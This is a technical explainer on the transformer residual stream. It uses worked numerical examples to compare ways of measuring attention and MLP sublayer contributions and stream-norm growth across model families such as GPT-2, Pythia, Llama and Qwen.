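# Comparing the residual stream and the contributions of attention and MLP sublayers across language models

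## What is the residual stream, and what do attention and MLP sublayers add to it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Inside the network, each token has a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and dozens of components add to that vector in turn. This running vector is called the residual stream. Researchers measure what each component adds to get a coarse picture of where in a network the computation happens. Comparing these measurements across models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen lets them separate general patterns from the peculiarities of one model.

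*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own. One component can influence a later one only through the stream, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it.

### Tokens, layers and sublayers

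Each position in the text has its own residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector the model looks up in a table with one entry for each token in its vocabulary. The vector's length is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). A standard layer has two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP block.

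An attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current token and to every token before it, transforms their vectors with learned matrices, and computes the weighted sum (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The results of all heads are added into one vector. In a sentence such as "The cat that chased the mice was tired", a head at the position of "was" could fetch the information that the subject is singular.

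A multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which many papers call a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, which typically makes it about four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original width. The MLP can use information from other positions only if attention has already brought it into the stream.

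### The update in two steps

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arithmetic of one layer for the pre-norm design, in which a normalisation step stands at the input of each sublayer. Most of the models in the comparisons follow this design, though some families normalise elsewhere. With hₗ for the stream that enters layer l:

aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

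ĥₗ = hₗ + aₗ

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + mₗ

The vector aₗ is the contribution of the attention sublayer, mₗ is the contribution of the MLP sublayer, and ĥₗ is the state of the stream between the two. Putting the second line into the fourth gives hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ, and therefore

aₗ + mₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.

Subtracting the residual stream before a layer from the stream after it gives the layer's total contribution. Splitting that total into its attention and MLP parts also requires either the intermediate state ĥₗ or the sublayer outputs.

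A layer's change to the residual stream is exactly the sum of the attention output aₗ and the MLP output mₗ, but mₗ depends on aₗ. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes this change as F(h) = ATTN(LN(h)) + FFN[LN{h + ATTN(LN(h))}], where LN is the normalisation and FFN is the MLP. The attention output appears twice, once as its own term and once inside the MLP's input, so deleting aₗ from a running model also changes mₗ.

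After the last layer, the stream equals h₀ plus every aₗ and every mₗ. The model normalises this vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Since matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole sum, so this split holds only if one treats that number as fixed.

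To interpret a paper's results, we need to know whether it measured the stream or the contributions added to it. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) makes this distinction explicitly and bases its main score on the accumulated stream. Adjacent states of the stream resemble each other even when the contributions do not. If seventeen contributions have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the sum of the first sixteen still has a cosine of 0.97 with the sum of all seventeen (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). So a high similarity between the streams of adjacent layers is no evidence that those layers add similar things.

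### What normalisation removes

Each sublayer computes from a normalised copy of the stream, while its output goes back into the original, which keeps its full length. Two versions of the normalisation are in common use. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts from every entry the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(z) = ((z − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

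The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift the result entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesised that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and not to the subtraction of the mean. Their RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, drops the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(z) = (z / RMS(z)) ⊙ γ, with RMS(z) = √(mean of zᵢ²)

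With γ set to one and β to zero, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of entries. Starting from (10, 30, 50, 70) gives exactly the same two results, so the overall length of the stream does not affect what a pre-norm sublayer computes.

The effect of a sublayer's contribution depends on its length relative to the stream's. Suppose a sublayer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10, its direction turns by about 27 degrees. If the stream has length 100, the same addition turns it by less than 3 degrees, and the next sublayer receives an almost unchanged input. Csordás and colleagues expect later layers to face this problem because the stream tends to lengthen as additions accumulate, while all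 sublayers output vectors of the same expected length at the start of training. Training can compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, counteracts this.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so a stream vector's Euclidean length, or stream norm, can overstate how much of the vector reaches a LayerNorm sublayer. For example, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) has length 9.2, but only 4.5 after its mean is subtracted. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. The two operations are the same when the mean is already zero, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives conditions under which one can centre the weights in advance and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing a model's predictions. Centring the weights this way makes the stream norms of LayerNorm and RMSNorm models comparable in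 this respect.

### Sequential and parallel layers

In the equations above the MLP comes after attention and has the attention output in its input. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen work in this sequential way. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe a parallel layer, in which both sublayers start from the same stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Attentionₗ(Norm₁(hₗ)) + MLPₗ(Norm₂(hₗ))

Black and colleagues ran the attention and MLP sublayers in parallel for speed. When a model is spread over several processors, they must exchange results for each addition to the stream, and the parallel form needs one exchange where the sequential form needs two. In an earlier codebase, the parallel form had raised throughput by 15%, with comparable loss early in training. Black and colleagues had meant both sublayers to share one normalisation, but accidentally gave each its own. They noticed the mistake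 too late to restart training, and later small experiments showed no difference in performance.

Pythia, a suite of models built for research, uses the parallel form at every size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) chose it for consistency, although the common advice was to avoid it in models below 6 billion parameters. They found that their models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

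The identity aₗ + mₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ still holds in a parallel layer, but the layer doesn't use the intermediate state ĥₗ, and mₗ no longer depends on the attention output of its own layer. The effect is clearest in the first layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that the first MLP in Pythia depends only on the current token, whereas the first MLP in GPT-2 already has context from other tokens. A difference between these families in what early MLPs add may therefore come entirely from how the sublayers are connected, not from training.

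### Why compare models at all

Much of what researchers know about the inside of language models comes from detailed work on one or two of them. Lad and colleagues included both sequential and parallel families to test whether their findings were general. Some findings do not hold across models. For example, a few entries of the stream, called massive activations, reach enormous values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero makes some models much worse at predicting text but hardly changes others. Falcon-7B became moderately worse, while Falcon-2-11B apparently did not become worse at all.

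*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a rule from earlier work by Sun and colleagues to LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen. Under this rule, an activation is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Only the comparison with the median carries over to a model whose activations are larger or smaller throughout, because the cutoff of 100 is fixed.

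The most practical case is steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs, for example to make refusals more likely. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains that one fixed strength would not transfer between the three models it covers, because the same value could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The paper instead sets the strength as a fraction of the stream's length at each token. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also reports strength relative to the stream, but divides by the stream's average length at that layer.

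Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how a comparison across models can go wrong. In their uncorrected procedure, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, as if the ability emerged with scale. But the same raw coefficient ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream norm across models, with no clear relation to model size. When they used relative strengths and chose the layer and strength on separate data, steering still worked at every size but showed no significant trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although the confidence interval leaves room for a moderate one. The apparent trend required raw coefficients, a particular way of scoring the output, and a fixed layer and strength. Correcting any one of them removed it.

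### Three obstacles to comparison

The absolute size of the residual stream is partly arbitrary. If the starting vectors of a pre-norm model and the output of every sublayer are multiplied by ten, every stream vector becomes ten times longer, but each normalisation divides the factor out and the predictions stay the same. Two models that compute the same function can therefore differ in stream size by any factor. The position-0 spike, a very large stream norm that many models develop at the first token of the sequence, can also distort averages over tokens. Gahtan and colleagues report a 310-fold peak at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and an 11-fold peak at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b.

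**Depth and width.** The sixteen models studied by Gahtan and colleagues have between 6 and 64 layers, and larger models do not always have more layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers for 1.5 billion parameters, while Pythia 6.9B has 32. Within Pythia, the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of width 1,024, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of width 2,048. Layer 12 is therefore in the middle of the smaller model but in the upper part of the larger one, and a single layer makes up a larger share of some models than of others. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 withstands the removal of a layer better than Pythia partly because each of its layers has fewer parameters. Width also affects the length of a vector. If its entries have a typical size of 1, the vector has length 23 at Pythia's smallest width, 512, and length 72 at its largest, 5,120.

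Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have residual streams of 4,096 entries, but entry 100 in one has no relation to entry 100 in the other. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so nothing makes training give a coordinate the same role in two models. Their argument leaves out normalisation, but it also holds for RMSNorm once the learned scale γ is merged into the next matrix, because a rotation preserves length. With LayerNorm, the rotation must also leave unchanged the direction along which all entries are equal. Subtracting one model's stream from another's, or taking the cosine between them, is therefore meaningless even when the widths match. Rotation does preserve lengths and angles within one model, as well as similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare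 how two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs.

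## How is a sublayer's change to the stream measured?

Because the coordinates of two models do not correspond, researchers first reduce each model's activations to lengths and angles and then compare those numbers. They use several such measures, which can rank the same two sublayers differently. A stream with only two entries is enough to show this. Let the stream entering a layer be h = (10, 0), and let the attention sublayer add a = (0, 3) and the MLP sublayer add m = (−2, 1). Then

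ĥ = h + a = (10, 3)

h′ = ĥ + m = (8, 4)

where ĥ is the state between the two sublayers, as before, and h′ is the stream that leaves the layer.

### Measures of length

The stream norm is the Euclidean length of the stream vector, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) for a model of width d. In the example, it goes from 10 to 10.44 after attention and then to 8.94 after the MLP. The growth factor across the layer, ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖, is therefore 0.89, which means the stream shortens by 11%. Neither the norm nor the growth factor measures direction. A layer that turned (10, 0) into (0, 10) would replace the whole vector but leave the stream norm at 10.

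The contribution norm is the length of the vector a sublayer adds to the stream. Here ‖a‖ = 3 and ‖m‖ = 2.24, and for the whole layer ‖a + m‖ = 4.47. This measure leaves out the stream itself. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that this omission matters even when comparing tokens within the same layer. A pre-norm sublayer receives only the normalised stream, so it can match its output to the stream norm only on average, not for each token.

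The relative norm divides a contribution by the stream it goes into. Csordás and colleagues use three versions:

- attention: ‖a‖ / ‖h‖ = 0.30
- MLP: ‖m‖ / ‖h + a‖ = 0.21
- whole layer: ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖ = 0.45

In a sequential layer, the MLP reads ĥ and adds its output to ĥ, so the denominator for its relative norm is ‖h + a‖. In a parallel layer, both sublayers read h, so the MLP's relative norm is ‖m‖ / ‖h‖ = 0.22. The sequential and parallel values are close here only because attention added little. If attention had added (0, 10), the same MLP contribution would have a relative norm of 0.16 in a sequential layer and 0.22 in a parallel one.

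The relative norm can fall even when contributions stay the same length, because the stream itself grows. Figliolia and Millidge work out an idealised case in which the stream starts at length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The stream entering layer l then has length √l, so the relative norm at that layer is 1/√l, which is 1 at the first layer, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth. Plotting the contribution norm next to the relative norm shows whether a fall comes from shorter contributions or a longer stream.

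Relative norm also leaves out direction. The vectors (4.47, 0), (−4.47, 0) and (0, 4.47) all have a relative norm of 0.45 when added to a stream of (10, 0). The first lengthens the stream to 14.47 and the second shortens it to 5.53, both without changing its direction. The third turns it by 24 degrees.

### Alignment and its limits

Alignment is the cosine between a contribution and the stream it goes into, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It uses the same pairs of vectors as the relative norm:

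- attention: cos(a, h) = 0
- MLP: cos(m, h + a) = −0.73
- whole layer: cos(a + m, h) = −0.45

Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero as writing a new feature to the stream, a negative cosine as erasing features, and a positive cosine as strengthening an existing feature. On this reading, attention in the example wrote a new feature and the MLP mostly erased features. The choice of reference matters more here than it did for the relative norm. In a parallel layer, for instance, the MLP's alignment would be cos(m, h) = −0.89.

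Alignment does not depend on the contribution's length, so an MLP that added (−0.002, 0.001) would also score −0.73 while barely changing the stream. Whether a cosine counts as large depends on the stream's width, d. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 entries typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016 (1/√d), so −0.1 would be far from chance, whereas −0.45 is unremarkable in two dimensions.

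Csordás and colleagues state two limits of their interpretation. The first is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than the stream has entries by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.5, and the stream contains only one of the features. If a sublayer writes the other, its alignment with the stream is 0.5, which looks like strengthening even though the feature is new.

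Their other limit is that the cosine does not reveal new features when a layer writes them while also erasing or strengthening old ones. The example layer adds (−2, 4) in total. Its alignment of −0.45 suggests erasure, yet it adds twice as much in the new direction as it removes from the old one. Mixing strengthening and erasure can also produce a misleading alignment of 0. If the stream is (6, 8) and a layer adds (4, −3), the alignment is 0, but the layer has only strengthened one existing coordinate and weakened the other, giving (10, 5).

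### The angle between successive states

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measure how far a layer turns the stream:

θ = arccos( h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

They prefer angles because normalisation removes the vector's length before each sublayer. In the example, θ is 26.6 degrees, or 0.46 radians. This is close to the 0.45 radians that Liu and colleagues gave each middle layer in their idealised path for a typical token through the 24-layer Pythia-410m.

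The angle and the growth factor both follow from the layer's relative norm r and its alignment c:

tan θ = r√(1 − c²) / (1 + rc)

‖h′‖² / ‖h‖² = 1 + 2rc + r²

The first formula holds as written when 1 + rc is positive, which means the stream turns by less than 90 degrees. With r = 0.447 and c = −0.447, tan θ is 0.5 and the squared growth factor is 0.8, which correspond to the 26.6 degrees and the 11% loss of length. A contribution that points exactly along the stream gives an angle of 0 whatever its length, so the angle does not measure pure lengthening.

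Some papers plot the cosine between successive states instead of the angle. Csordás and colleagues found that this cosine is often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 70B and considered the contributions more informative. The cosine is less informative partly because it hardly changes at small angles. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to 2.6 degrees and one of 0.99 to 8.1 degrees, so a threefold difference in angle is barely visible on a plot that runs from 0 to 1.

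Liu and colleagues also record the angle between the total contributions of neighbouring layers, (hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) and (hₗ₊₂ − hₗ₊₁), which shows whether the stream keeps moving in the same direction. They also record the angle between each state and the final one. The turns at successive layers need not add up to the net turn, the angle between the first and last states. In the two-dimensional example, the 16.7 degrees from attention and 9.9 degrees from the MLP add up to the layer's 26.6 because both turns go the same way. In thousands of dimensions, each turn can go in a different direction, so the sum of the turns usually exceeds the net turn.

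### Parallel and orthogonal parts

Any contribution Δ can be split into a part along the stream z that receives it and a part at right angles to it. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, write the split as

α = Δ·z / ‖z‖²

Δ∥ = αz and Δ⊥ = Δ − αz

so that the new stream is (1 + α)z + Δ⊥. The parallel part rescales what was there, and the orthogonal part adds a new direction. For a single sublayer, z is the state just before the addition; for a whole layer, z is the layer's input. The example layer has α = −0.2, which shrinks the first coordinate from 10 to 8, and an orthogonal part of length 4. For the MLP alone, measured against ĥ, α is −0.16, and the parallel and orthogonal parts have lengths 1.63 and 1.53. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Residual Connections*, had earlier used the same split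 to train image classifiers that add only the orthogonal part to the stream.

He and colleagues summarise the split as the ratio ‖Δ∥‖ / ‖Δ⊥‖, which is 0 for attention, 1.06 for the MLP and 0.5 for the layer. The ratio equals |c| / √(1 − c²), so it contains the same information as the alignment c without its sign. A layer that added (2, 4) instead of (−2, 4) would also have a ratio of 0.5, although it would lengthen the stream to 12.65 and turn it by only 18.4 degrees. The ratio has no upper limit. It is about 7 at an alignment of 0.99 and 22 at 0.999, so a few nearly parallel contributions can dominate an average.

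### One layer, several answers

The table compares the measures for the example. Its last column shows what happens when h, a and m all become 100 times longer.

| Measure | Attention | MLP | Whole layer | All vectors × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norm | 3 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 100 times larger |
| Change in stream norm | +0.44 | −1.50 | −1.06 | 100 times larger |
| Growth factor | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.89 | unchanged |
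| Relative norm | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.45 | unchanged |
| Alignment | 0 | −0.73 | −0.45 | unchanged |
| Angle turned | 16.7° | 9.9° | 26.6° | unchanged |
| Length of orthogonal part | 3 | 1.53 | 4 | 100 times larger |
| Parallel-to-orthogonal ratio | 0 | 1.06 | 0.5 | unchanged |

In this layer, attention has a larger effect than the MLP when measured by contribution norm, relative norm or angle, but the MLP changes the stream norm more than three times as much as attention does. A plot of the stream norm alone would show that the layer shortens its input slightly, but would not show the turn of 26.6 degrees.

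Rescaling all of a pre-norm model's stream vectors and contributions together does not change its predictions, so only the measures marked "unchanged" can be compared directly between models. Multiplying the stream alone by 100, however, lowers attention's relative norm from 0.30 to 0.003. None of these measures gives the effect on the model's output, which requires an intervention such as layer skipping. All of them describe one token at a time, whereas CKA compares whole sets of activations.

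### Dividing a layer between attention and the MLP

Attention's share of the summed norms is ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖m‖), or 3 / 5.24 = 0.57 in the example. It would be natural to read this as 57% of the layer's change, but the layer's contribution has length 4.47, not 5.24. The lengths of two vectors add up only when the vectors point the same way. In general,

‖a + m‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖m‖² + 2 a·m

which here is 9 + 5 + 6 = 20. With the same two lengths, the total could be anything from 0.76, if a and m pointed in opposite directions, to 5.24. If the MLP had added (0, −3), it would have cancelled attention completely. The layer would have changed nothing, and attention's share would still be 0.5. Relative norms do not add up either (0.30 and 0.21 against 0.45), and in a sequential layer they also have different denominators.

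Projecting both contributions onto the layer's total gives parts that add up to the total's length. Attention then accounts for 2.68 of the 4.47 and the MLP for 1.79, a split of 60 to 40. But if a sublayer's contribution points against the total, its part is negative, so the parts can't always be read as shares.

Lad and colleagues report the ratio ‖a‖ / ‖m‖, which is 1.34 in the example. A ratio q converts to a share of q / (1 + q) for a single token, but not for averages. If attention's output is three times as long as the MLP's at one token and a third as long at another, the mean ratio is 1.67, suggesting that attention dominates, while the mean share is 0.5. Neither measure takes the stream into account, so both can stay constant from the first layer to the last while the influence of both sublayers on the stream collapses.

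### Averaging over tokens

Papers usually report one number per layer, averaged over many tokens, and the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. He and colleagues compute their ratio for every token and then take the mean. The alternative is to average the lengths first:

mean of ratios = mean(‖Δ‖ / ‖h‖)

ratio of means = mean(‖Δ‖) / mean(‖h‖)

Suppose 100 tokens each receive a contribution of length 4.47. The stream has length 10 for 99 of them and length 1,000 for the first token, because of a position-0 spike. The mean of ratios is 0.44, close to the ratio for an ordinary token. The ratio of means is 0.22, because the single long stream roughly doubles the average length. But a few tokens with very short streams can inflate the mean of ratios.

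Oh and colleagues describe a variant of the orthogonal split, tested on convolutional image networks, that joins all positions of an input into one long vector before computing α. This α is an average of the positions' separate α values, weighted by squared stream norm. For the 100 tokens above, the first token would get 99% of the weight, so α should be computed separately for each token in a language model.

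Averaging a signed measure across tokens can also hide effects that cancel out. If half the tokens have an alignment of +0.5 and half have −0.5, the mean is 0, the same as for a layer that writes at right angles to the stream at every token. Showing the spread across tokens next to the mean, as Liu and colleagues do for their angles, distinguishes the two cases.

The text samples also differ. Csordás and colleagues use 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for most of their measurements. Lad and colleagues use a million tokens from the Pile, a broad text collection, because both Pythia and GPT-2 trained on text of this kind. Liu and colleagues use about two million tokens of web text from 4,800 documents, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, and exclude the padding added to shorter ones. Two papers may therefore report different values for the same measure because of the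 text rather than the models.

### Where activations are read

Most software can return the stream between layers as a list of states. Liu and colleagues get theirs this way from the Hugging Face library, where a model with L layers returns L + 1 states, starting with the embedding. The list doesn't include ĥ or the separate contributions. To get those, the researcher must record each sublayer's output during the run, immediately before it is added to the stream. If the model normalises that output before adding it, the contribution is the normalised vector.

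Recording the outputs directly is also more accurate than subtracting neighbouring states. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. Adding 0.2 to an entry of 100 therefore leaves 100, so subtraction gives a contribution of 0, whereas the recorded output is 0.2.

Hugging Face's code for GPT-2 and Llama applies the final normalisation to the last state in the list before storing it. If the example layer were the last one, and the final RMSNorm had learned scales γ = (0.5, 2), the stored state would be (0.63, 1.26) instead of (8, 4). The normalisation alone would shorten the state from 8.94 to 1.41 and turn it by 37 degrees. Liu and colleagues find turns of almost 90 degrees at the last layer of Pythia-410m. Part of that turn could come from the final normalisation, because they describe the last state only as the one before the output head,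 which could mean either before or after the normalisation.

Differences in numbering also cause mismatches. Csordás and colleagues use hₗ for the stream that enters layer l, while Liu and colleagues use it for the stream that leaves layer l. A shift of one layer moves a point by 17% of the depth in a 6-layer model, but by less than 2% in a 64-layer model.

He and colleagues also measure earlier, inside attention. Each head computes a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token it attends to, and an output matrix then maps the sum into the stream. They split the sum into parts parallel and orthogonal to the current token's own value vector. This separates the information a token passes to itself from what it gathers from other tokens, before the output matrix mixes the two. A parallel part measured here is not comparable with one measured in the stream, because the reference vectors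 differ.

### What weight preprocessing changes

Before measuring anything, Lad and colleagues rewrite every model's weights using a library called TransformerLens and a recipe from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). The recipe is meant to remove differences in how models store their weights that don't affect what they compute.

The first step folds the learned scale γ and shift β of each LayerNorm into the sublayer that follows. If a sublayer multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix W and adds a bias b, then

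W′ = W diag(γ) and b′ = b + Wβ

give the same output from a LayerNorm without γ and β. Folding leaves the stream and all contributions exactly as they were, so every measure in the table keeps its value. It changes the weights and the normalised vector that a sublayer receives, which matters to anyone who compares weights or reads activations at that point.

Lad and colleagues next centre the weights. They subtract the mean from each column of the matrices that write to the stream, and from the biases, because LayerNorm removes whatever a sublayer writes equally to all entries. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that the output of the next LayerNorm stays the same, since subtracting the mean twice has the same effect as subtracting it once. Lad and colleagues also centre the matrices that read the stream, and they centre the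 output matrix because adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the probabilities.

Unlike folding, centring the writing matrices changes the measured contributions. With a third entry of zero added, the example vectors are h = (10, 0, 0) and a = (0, 3, 0). Centring turns them into (6.67, −3.33, −3.33) and (−1, 2, −1). Attention's relative norm stays at 0.30, but its alignment goes from 0 to −0.5. The MLP's relative norm rises from 0.21 to 0.30. For a model with LayerNorm, the centred values better describe what later sublayers receive. The example exaggerates the effect, because centring removes one of three directions here but one of thousands in a real model. The effect is still large wherever the entries of the stream have a large common mean.

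*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* notes that embeddings do not have a mean of zero and adds a centring step after them. Without this step, the stream still contains the embedding's mean even when the sublayers' contributions are centred, so the relative norm divides the norm of a centred vector by the norm of an uncentred one.

Lad and colleagues could treat all their models identically because GPT-2, Pythia and Phi all use LayerNorm. Folding γ also works for RMSNorm models such as Llama, but centring would change these models' predictions. A comparison between GPT-2 and Llama should therefore use centred vectors for GPT-2 and uncentred vectors for Llama.

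Preprocessing cannot remove LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation σ, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains. σ differs from token to token and is not in the weights, so measuring it requires running the model on text.

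## How fast does the stream grow from layer to layer in different models?

The growth measured in real models can be compared with curves for two idealised cases, one where contributions have constant length and one where their length grows in proportion to the stream's.

### Two reference cases

When every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles, the stream norm grows as the square root of the layer number, as in the idealised case of Figliolia and Millidge. The angles need to be right only on average. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same growth for independent random contributions v of length 1:

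E‖v₁ + … + v_L‖² = E‖v₁‖² + … + E‖v_L‖² = L

The dot products between different contributions drop out because they average to zero. If the additions are equal in size and point along the stream instead, the norm grows linearly with depth. Figliolia and Millidge expect roughly linear growth early in training, when layer outputs still point in about the same direction as the token's embedding.

Now suppose that every layer adds a fixed fraction r of the current stream norm, always at the same alignment c. Every layer then has the same growth factor,

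g = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

and the stream grows exponentially. The table starts both streams at length 1. With equal additions, every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles. With a fixed fraction, every layer adds about 30% of the stream norm at right angles, which makes g equal to 1.045.

| Layer | Stream norm, equal additions | Relative norm, equal additions | Stream norm, fixed fraction | Relative norm, fixed fraction |
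|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 7.9 | 0.30 |
| 96 | 9.8 | 0.10 | 65 | 0.30 |

The two streams have similar lengths at layer 48, although that layer has twice as much relative influence in one model as in the other. The growth factor from the first layer to the last therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Plotting the length at every layer on a logarithmic scale does distinguish them, because exponential growth appears as a straight line and square-root growth flattens out.

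For the stream to keep growing exponentially in a pre-norm model, later layers must produce longer outputs. Every sublayer receives an input of about the same length, so if all layers had weights of the same size, each could add at most some fixed length B. The stream norm after L layers could then not exceed ‖h₀‖ + LB, so growth would be at most linear.

This difference appears during training. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the variance of the stream's entries rises linearly with depth in pre-norm models. When the entries have zero mean, their variance is proportional to the squared norm, so the norm grows with the square root of depth. *Peri-LN* (2025) also describes linear growth of the variance at initialisation, but reports exponential growth once training has changed the weights.

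*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests a reason for the change. To overwrite a stream of length √L, the next layer needs an output of similar length, so training favours longer outputs in later layers. If every layer's output were as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 per layer, or a factor of nearly 17 million over 48 layers. The norm grows far more slowly than this in trained models.

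### Growth in GPT-2 XL and other early models

An early comparison from 2023 covers the GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia model families. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or about 4.9-fold in total. If each layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream, the norm would grow only √(41/5)-fold, or about 2.9-fold. The measurement uses dozens of short texts and leaves out position 0. In most of the other models, the norm also grows roughly exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the smallest ones, GPT-2 small and its compressed version DistilGPT2, growth is faster than exponential, so the growth factor per layer rises with depth.

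In some models from EleutherAI, the research group that built GPT-Neo and Pythia, the stream norm falls in later layers. The formula for g implies that a layer shortens the stream only if its alignment is below −r/2, which is −0.15 for a contribution of 30% of the stream norm. Random directions in a wide stream have cosines very close to zero, so the norm can fall steadily only if layers systematically cancel part of what is already in the stream.

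Cancellation is difficult in a pre-norm model because normalisation removes the stream's length from the sublayer's input. Suppose the streams at two tokens point in the same direction but have lengths 10 and 20, and a feature contributes 3 to the first and 6 to the second. After normalisation the two inputs are identical, so the sublayer writes the same correction to both. A correction of −3 removes the whole feature from the first stream but only half of it from the second. Cancellation can still work if the stream's length is predictable enough, which may be the case in the EleutherAI models.

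*Training heritage can matter more than scale in transformer dynamics*, an unreviewed forum post by Davide, likewise reports that EleutherAI models mostly shrink the signal while GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models expand it. But the result depends on which layers are measured. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 3.7 in Pythia, both from EleutherAI, over five layers that exclude the final ones. The stream can therefore grow through much of an EleutherAI model and still shrink near the end.

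### What 4.5% growth implies about the contributions

A growth factor of 1.045 does not mean that each layer adds 4.5% of the stream norm. Solving the formula for r gives

r = −c + √(c² + g² − 1)

so the size of the contribution depends on its alignment. The table gives the values for g = 1.045.

| Alignment of the layer's contribution | Relative norm needed | Angle the stream turns |
|---|---|---|
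| 1 | 0.045 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 4.0° |
| 0.3 | 0.127 | 6.6° |
| 0 | 0.303 | 16.9° |
| −0.3 | 0.727 | 41.6° |

A layer that adds 4.5% along the stream and a layer that adds 30% at right angles have the same growth factor, but only the second changes the stream's direction. A contribution that points partly against the stream has to be even longer to produce the same growth, because part of it cancels what was already there. Growth of 4.5% therefore gives only a lower limit on the contributions. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of the attention and MLP contributions must add up to at least 4.5% of the norm of the stream entering the layer.

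In GPT-2 XL, the stream grows far more than it would if the measured contributions were at right angles to it, and far less than it would if they were parallel to it. The contributions must therefore reinforce the stream to some extent. A layer with positive alignment and 4.5% growth has a relative norm between 0.045 and 0.303.

### Where the longer outputs come from

In GPT-2 XL, the MLP contributions follow the growth trend of 4.5% per layer. The attention contributions are shorter and follow the trend until about layer 30, then grow more slowly. Llama 3.1 70B is further from the fixed-fraction case. Csordás and colleagues found that its stream grows rapidly, while its sublayer outputs seem to grow more slowly.

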